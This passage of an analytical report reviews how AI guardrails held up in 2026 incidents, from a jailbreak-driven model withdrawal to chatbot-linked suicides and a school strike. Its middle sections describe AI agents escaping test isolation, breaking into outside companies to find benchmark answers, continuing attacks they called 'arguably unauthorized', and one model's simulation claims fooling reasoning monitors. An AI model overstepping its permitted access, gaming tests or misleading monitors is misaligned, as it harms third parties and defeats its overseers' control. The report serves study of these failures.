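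Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly when the disclosure embarrassed it. Outsiders cannot judge between the accounts without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share.

The effect on other employees may matter more than who was right. Evaluators can request only the documents they know about, and they often learn from staff that a test went badly or that a monitoring system has a gap. If employees think a frank answer could get them fired, they will give evaluators the official documents and little else. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, but those monitors would learn far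 less if staff were afraid to talk to them.

California's whistleblower rules probably do not protect employees who talk to METR's evaluators, because METR is a private organisation, not a public authority. Before an investigation begins, companies could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing what their staff may tell the evaluators.

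## Case reports: a withdrawn model, escaped agents and AI-assisted cyberattacks

Real events tested several guardrails between June and December 2026. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. By autumn, attackers were using their own AI tools much more often. None of these cases is publicly known to have reached the legal threshold for a catastrophe, but they are the best evidence so far of what happens when people have to rely on a guardrail in a hurry.

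### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a government order to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

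On 26 June the government let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

Officials cited national security but gave no details in the letter. Their concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find some software flaws and show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely hindered attackers interested in those flaws. Officials could have repeated the comparison, since the other models were publicly available.

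The government's decision to stop first and investigate afterwards was still reasonable. Three days after the release, nobody could be sure how much else the jailbreak would let users do, and Anthropic says the underlying model is better at hacking than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Withholding the reasons from the company that had to fix the problem is harder to defend. Anthropic says officials initially gave it only verbal evidence.

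Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation thought highly of the original safeguards, which makes it odd that the same department ordered the withdrawal. It is unclear how much say the testers had in the decision.

Anthropic secured the model's return partly by training a new classifier to block the reported technique, though the classifier also produces more false positives in ordinary programming. This closed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but probably does little to keep attackers from finding the same flaws. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks, and it is one of the weaker models that Anthropic had found could identify those flaws.

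Anthropic's promises may matter more than the classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic itself gave a more specific list. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them. It will also tell officials about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for government tests, and set up teams for joint research.

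### What the order showed about government power

The US government can take an American company's model off the market within hours, without a new law or court hearing. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a case it calls the first in which a government intervention suspended general access to a model.

But export controls were a poor fit for the danger. They restrict foreigners, so the order still allowed Americans to use Fable 5, including any criminals among them who knew the jailbreak. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company that had them could obey a similar order while keeping its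 model available to Americans in the country.

The case is weaker evidence about the government's judgement, because most of the public details come from Anthropic and officials may have known something they could not publish. Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak, but one case cannot show whether it would have caused harm if the model had stayed online.

Outside testing worked, since Amazon's researchers found the weakness within days and the government heard about it. Fable 5's classifiers failed, although apparently on a task that was not very dangerous. There was no agreed rule for when a jailbreak is bad enough to justify withdrawing a model, and the industry began drafting its severity scale only afterwards. Anthropic warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company does want officials to be able to block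 unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Writers at DeepLearning.AI doubt that the government should intervene at all, and say that if it does, companies need to know the standard in advance.

OpenAI's next models soon faced restrictions too. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, which include Sol, before their wider release in July. The June executive order had made such previews voluntary, but a company that had seen what the government did to Fable 5 might find it hard to refuse one.

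A preview of that kind concerns what the public will be able to do with a model, and offers little protection against what the model does inside the company. In the same month, Sol took part in a break-in during one of OpenAI's own tests.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It ran them without the safeguards its products use to limit hacking, because the test was meant to find the most the models could do. Safety therefore depended on keeping the agents off the internet. They reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research model did most of the damage.

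The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet | One OpenAI team noticed some of this, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the later incident |
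| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it did not need to stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 July | Continued attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face, which had contained the break-in, announced it publicly |
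| 19 to 21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated a new alert, linked it to Hugging Face and announced its part |

The agents were trying to cheat on their test and had worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in messages during the break-in. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they kept going because they had read that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

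Some of the agents' written reasoning shows they considered whether the attack was allowed. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. The UK AI Security Institute found the same behaviour in its cheating tests, but in this case the target was a real company.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained some internal data, according to the OpenAI report. They also got into accounts on four other services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The harm was a security breach and weeks of repairs, but it could have been much worse if the test answers had been on a hospital's network.

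In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But according to the August timeline, the alert that led to the discovery came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

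The victim's monitoring was therefore the guardrail that worked. OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed, and so did its response to the early warnings. Stopping the test on 27 June required no new technology. The staff on duty had an alert and knew which test had caused it, but they let the test continue. OpenAI also lacked a monitor that read the agents' reasoning and actions during the tests and alerted someone with the authority to stop them.

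### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' internet access and put risky tests in more isolated environments. It is also expanding its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning. Serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.

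OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and future agents may behave differently.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents.

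In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded on 23 July with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems. OpenAI could already shut its agents down, but the main problem was that it did not realise it needed to. It also believed it had stopped every model in the research family by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

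### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. All four tests came from the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

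| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
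| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Such failures were rare. In the first search, Anthropic found a real break-in in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect even rare failures to happen.

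Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company had reached by the end of July had not detected the attacks. The public software library that Mythos 5 used had an automatic security system, which removed the malicious program after about an hour. The tests' isolation failed, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked carefully that the internet connection was off. Disclosure by a competitor was an effective guardrail in this case, because Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

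The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem with the supply of tests rather than four independent model failures. That describes well how the models reached the internet, but it does not explain what they did there. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they test unreleased models without safeguards.

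In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty setup. Its models had been told that everything was simulated, and the company thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe this. By September it had changed its mind. Anthropic now says that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of causing harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

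The replays also made the most reassuring case less reassuring. In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. But when researchers reran that test from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it had stopped in the original run partly by luck. A single outcome, good or bad, is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

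Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's classifiers and the company's new live monitors would each have blocked all three. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5, because they accepted its repeated claims that it was in a simulation. This result should worry OpenAI, whose new protections rely heavily on monitors that read reasoning, although they also look at what the agents do.

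At both companies, the models escaped during tests meant to make them safer. The product safeguards that might have prevented these attacks were deliberately turned off. The escapes are not a reason to stop testing, but a law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities should also require developers to contain the models during those tests.

### The European inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office has sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies. She said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their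 models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it has only requested information and is still assessing the replies. It also wants to know whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations.

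The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that it covers both companies' incidents because they happened during testing. Others argue that the companies may have failed in their duty to assess and reduce their models' risks, even if the failure occurred during internal research.

The Commission's case is probably stronger for the models that the companies sell, such as Sol and Opus 4.7, than for those they never meant to release. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was only for internal use. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest rules would not cover internal use, where the most capable models may be running with the fewest safeguards. It is too early in the inquiries to tell whether European enforcement works.

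### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

After its incident, OpenAI predicted that criminals would soon use groups of agents deliberately. Attackers were already using AI more by the autumn, though not necessarily in groups of agents. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

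The British agency found that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. Both methods get around companies' expensive guardrails. No company monitors the use of a downloaded model. Resold access defeats identity checks because the company has checked the seller, not the attacker. It may also make misuse harder to spot, since one account could contain requests from many customers.

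The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. The incidents at the AI companies partly support this. Anthropic's models mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. After the Hugging Face break-in, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended similarly familiar precautions, isolating any system that runs untrusted code and keeping track of credentials. But OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws, which Hugging Face could not have repaired in advance.

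Even good defences let more attacks through when there are more attempts. If a hospital stops 99% of attacks, 100 attacks a year will lead to about one break-in, and 1,000 will lead to about ten. The hospital would have to stop 99.9% of those 1,000 attacks to keep break-ins at about one a year. Cheap AI can therefore increase the harm by increasing the number of attacks, even if no single attack becomes more skilful.

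Ordinary security was the guardrail that worked where organisations had it. Companies lost control over who used their models when sellers passed on their access, and open models never had such control. The warnings are weak evidence of how much of the increase AI caused. Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, and they may have found more cases because they had started looking. The British agency's reassuring estimate also covers only the attacks it saw, and it is probably least likely to see those by the best attackers.

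## Deaths already linked to AI systems

The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere injured nobody, but people have died in other cases involving AI. Families have sued over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. A Canadian province has sued over a school shooting, and United Nations investigators have examined a missile strike on a school in Iran. These cases provide evidence of how guardrails performed when lives were at stake.

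### Suicides and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him prepare for his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended a conversation or intervened.

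OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 reply to the court. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. No trial had tested either account by then. Both sets of numbers could be right, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give a disastrous answer. The terms-of-use argument may matter in court, but it is a poor defence of the safeguard, which exists for people trying to harm themselves.

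Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024 after what his mother described as a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them. When his family sued, the company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. Character.AI settled this and several other families' suits in early 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

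In a new suit, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. A safeguard designed to detect signs of despair would probably miss a calm question about a dose.

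### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages might give an answer that broke the company's rules.

This happens partly because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation. At the start, that text is just the developer's instructions and one question, much like the short examples developers often use to train safe behaviour. After several hundred messages, most of the text is earlier messages, including the model's own affectionate or compliant replies, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, the software has to drop or shorten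 the oldest parts, which may include the user's first clear mention of suicide. A classifier that judges each message separately can also miss a user's decline when it is obvious only over several weeks.

Sending more messages also raises the risk, as repeated jailbreak attempts do, even if the user never tries to defeat the safeguard. If a model gives a harmful answer to one sensitive message in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 such messages has a 63% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer.

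Refusing to talk about suicide would avoid some of these failures but could cause others, because a suicidal person who gets a refusal may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. Developers therefore train their models to stay in the conversation, show concern and suggest human help. This is much harder to get right than refusing to help with a pathogen, where the developer loses little by having the model refuse.

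### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. A safeguard that failed 1% of them would fail about 12,000 people a week.

The estimate is uncertain because, as OpenAI cautioned, such conversations are rare and hard to detect. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of the estimated total. The software could also miss people who hide their intentions.

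A large user base also makes it hard to tell whether chatbots cause suicides. The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have used it in their last weeks. Dozens of lawsuits therefore do not show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate.

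No one can conclude that ChatGPT is harmless either. If it raised the rate among its users by 1%, it would cause about 700 extra deaths a year, spread over many countries, and researchers would struggle to find them in national statistics. Lawsuits would not reveal a 1% reduction, because the families of the roughly 700 people saved each year would have no reason to sue.

There is a little evidence that chatbots help some people. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Of these students, 3% said Replika had stopped them from considering suicide. But the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died.

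Companies often introduce new features to some users before others. They could produce better evidence by choosing the first group at random and comparing how often people in each group later showed signs of a crisis. But this would measure only what users wrote to the chatbot, unless researchers could link the chats to medical records with the users' consent.

The transcripts can show that a safeguard failed, for example because a model gave an answer its developer had forbidden or a warning led to no action, but they cannot show whether the person would have lived if the safeguard had worked.

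### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI closed her account but did not tell the police. After the attack, the company said she had later opened a second account.

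British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. The suit alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. This claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the shooter (Global News, 2026, *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*). If that is true, the model's trained refusals may have failed as well as the company's procedure for reporting threats. The province's attorney general told reporters that OpenAI has refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), which makes the company's judgement harder to check.

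OpenAI said in February that it referred users to the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that this account had not met that standard in 2025. It then loosened the standard and said it would report the same account today. The province argues that OpenAI never made the reforms it promised, despite Altman's public apologies, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

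Since a 1976 court ruling, therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. People who want companies to report more often can cite this duty as a precedent. But a company's reviewers have to separate real plans from fiction, jokes and anger among hundreds of millions of users, using only text, whereas a therapist has met the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week.

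An invented example shows the trade-off. If reviewers flag 8,000 accounts a year for alarming talk about violence and eight of those users will attack someone, reporting every account would alert the police to all eight, but the other 7,992 reports would be about people who were not going to attack. A stricter rule might produce 100 reports that included four of the attackers. The police could investigate those properly, but the other four attackers would go unreported. False alarms can also do harm, because a police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and users who expect to be reported may stop asking for help.

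British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP, Canada's national police, had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI would have given officers new evidence of violent intentions, but nobody can know whether they would have acted on it in time.

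### What companies and states changed

A month after the Raine suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, restrict how the teenager uses ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the software detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter settings to those who were probably under 18. The controls do not help teenagers whose parents don't know they use ChatGPT, and age estimates will sometimes be wrong. Character.AI went further in 2025 by ending open-ended conversations for under-18s (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

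States have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for responding to suicidal users, such as referring them to crisis services, and to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. If a company knows a user is a minor, California's law also requires it to remind them every three hours to take a break. The California law also lets people harmed by a violation sue.

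Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. These suits could force changes for every user, while a settlement with a family may only change who bears the cost.

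The best public measurements of improvement come from OpenAI and concern its models' answers. In October 2025 it tested a new version of its GPT-5 model on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It reported that 91% of the answers met its standards, as scored by automated graders, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. But clinicians who rated a sample of answers on mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

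Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the new controls or laws have reduced suicides or suicide attempts. From July 2027, companies covered by California's law must report every year how often they refer users to crisis services. Those figures will be hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting distress.

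Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had paid to settle lawsuits and faced the prospect of more, but it also cited high running costs, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that litigation drives dangerous products off the market. The product may well survive, since Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app and its ongoing business with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The business was once valued at more than $1 billion, and the low sale price suggests that future victims might have recovered little from the old company.

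Users' private conversations were among the assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, saying that the data came from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it told them that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". The company said in December that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s, but it can keep that promise only if it knows which users are under 18.

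### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, mostly children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and that the attack was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). An initial US military inquiry had also found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has not published its findings.

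Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the targeting data, about seven years old, did not identify it as a school. At least one analyst had raised the problem with a colleague years earlier, according to Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing*, but officials never updated the data and kept reapproving the site as a target. More recently, according to CNN's sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's targeting software had displayed repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and people had ignored them for "expediency".

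AI's part in the strike is disputed. US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the site probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet.

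Later reports described a larger role for AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Erfan's headline puts more blame on AI than the review's list of causes does. These reports may be compatible with the earlier ones, because software can recommend a target that people wrongly put on a list years before.

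Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether or how the military used Claude to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA. A developer without that information cannot monitor military use as it would an ordinary user's, so any protection has to come from the military's own procedures.

The main protection was the rule that a human decides. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said people had approved the strike. If so, the military followed the rule and still hit the school. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, but Albergotti's sources said people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. A human check adds little protection when the human relies on the same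 faulty record as the software.

The speed of the campaign may have made careful checking harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets long before, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But former officials told O'Connor that the people using these systems may be unable to keep up.

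US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could catch similar mistakes if the software checks sources that the analysts did not use, such as current public maps. It could also make reviewers less careful if they treat the software's approval as proof. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, objects that the Pentagon still has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. By contrast, although the break-in by its agents injured nobody, OpenAI responded by adopting a default pause for serious alerts.

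The Minab strike killed about three times as many people as the threshold in American state laws on catastrophic risk. Those laws exempt lawful federal activity. Even if a court found the strike unlawful, the laws might still not cover it, because Cooper's account suggests that people oversaw the AI.

### How far the lessons extend to mass-casualty attacks

The suicides are weak evidence about whether biological safeguards would work. A developer that cannot block every conversation about sadness can still block nearly all questions about virology, as Anthropic did at first with Fable 5, if it accepts that some scientists will be annoyed. The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is more relevant, because someone trying to make a weapon might need help over many weeks, and a model that becomes more compliant as a conversation grows would help him.

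Minab is a warning about relying on human approval for AI agents that act quickly. A person who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day using only the agent's own summaries is likely to approve the harmful ones too. Approval is a stronger guardrail when the person has time, a separate source of information and permission to say no.

Tumbler Ridge is the closest parallel to a mass-casualty attack, because a company would face the same decision about whether to report a user who seemed to be planning one. Reporting is worthwhile when the chance that it would prevent an attack, multiplied by the harm the attack would do, is greater than the downsides of reporting, including the harm from false alarms. If a 1 in 100 chance justifies a report about an attack that could kill 10 people, a 1 in 100,000 chance justifies one about an attack that could kill 10,000, provided the downsides are the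 same.

At that level nearly every report would be a false alarm, and local police could not tell which ones to take seriously. Companies would need to send the reports to a specialist team that understood biology and could make discreet enquiries, such as asking DNA suppliers about a user's recent orders.

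## Evidence from driverless cars and older dangerous industries

Traffic crashes and workplace injuries happen often enough that researchers can check whether a guardrail reduced them. Regulators and companies in older industries have tried much of what people now propose for frontier AI, including permits, inspections, self-regulation and letting manufacturers do some of the checking. Driverless cars are the closest comparison, because they are AI systems that can kill people and they need a permit in California.

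### Permits, crash reports and recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with permission to test with a driver and six that had received a permit to test without one. It said only Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had a deployment permit. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers, as CPUC (2026) explained when it approved a request from Waymo.

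The federal government does not approve new cars before they go on sale. But since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. If cars turn out to have a safety defect, the company has to recall them, which for a driverless car may only mean updating its software.

### Waymo's crash record

The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers found significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or caused suspected serious injuries. The biggest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

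Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, have since made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers don't tell the police about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo had to report almost any physical contact. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They excluded 78% as too minor.

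That left 64 crashes involving Waymo cars with no human driver, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. At least 14 of them injured someone, a rate 81% lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 68% to 89%). Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The reduction in crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix.

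Waymo's own figures show 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles. This is strong evidence that its cars cause fewer ordinary injuries, but crash counts miss some dangerous behaviour. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions cars that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In the insurance institute's data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time. Even for a product that millions of people use, measuring the rarest and worst outcomes takes a long time.

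### How Cruise lost its permits

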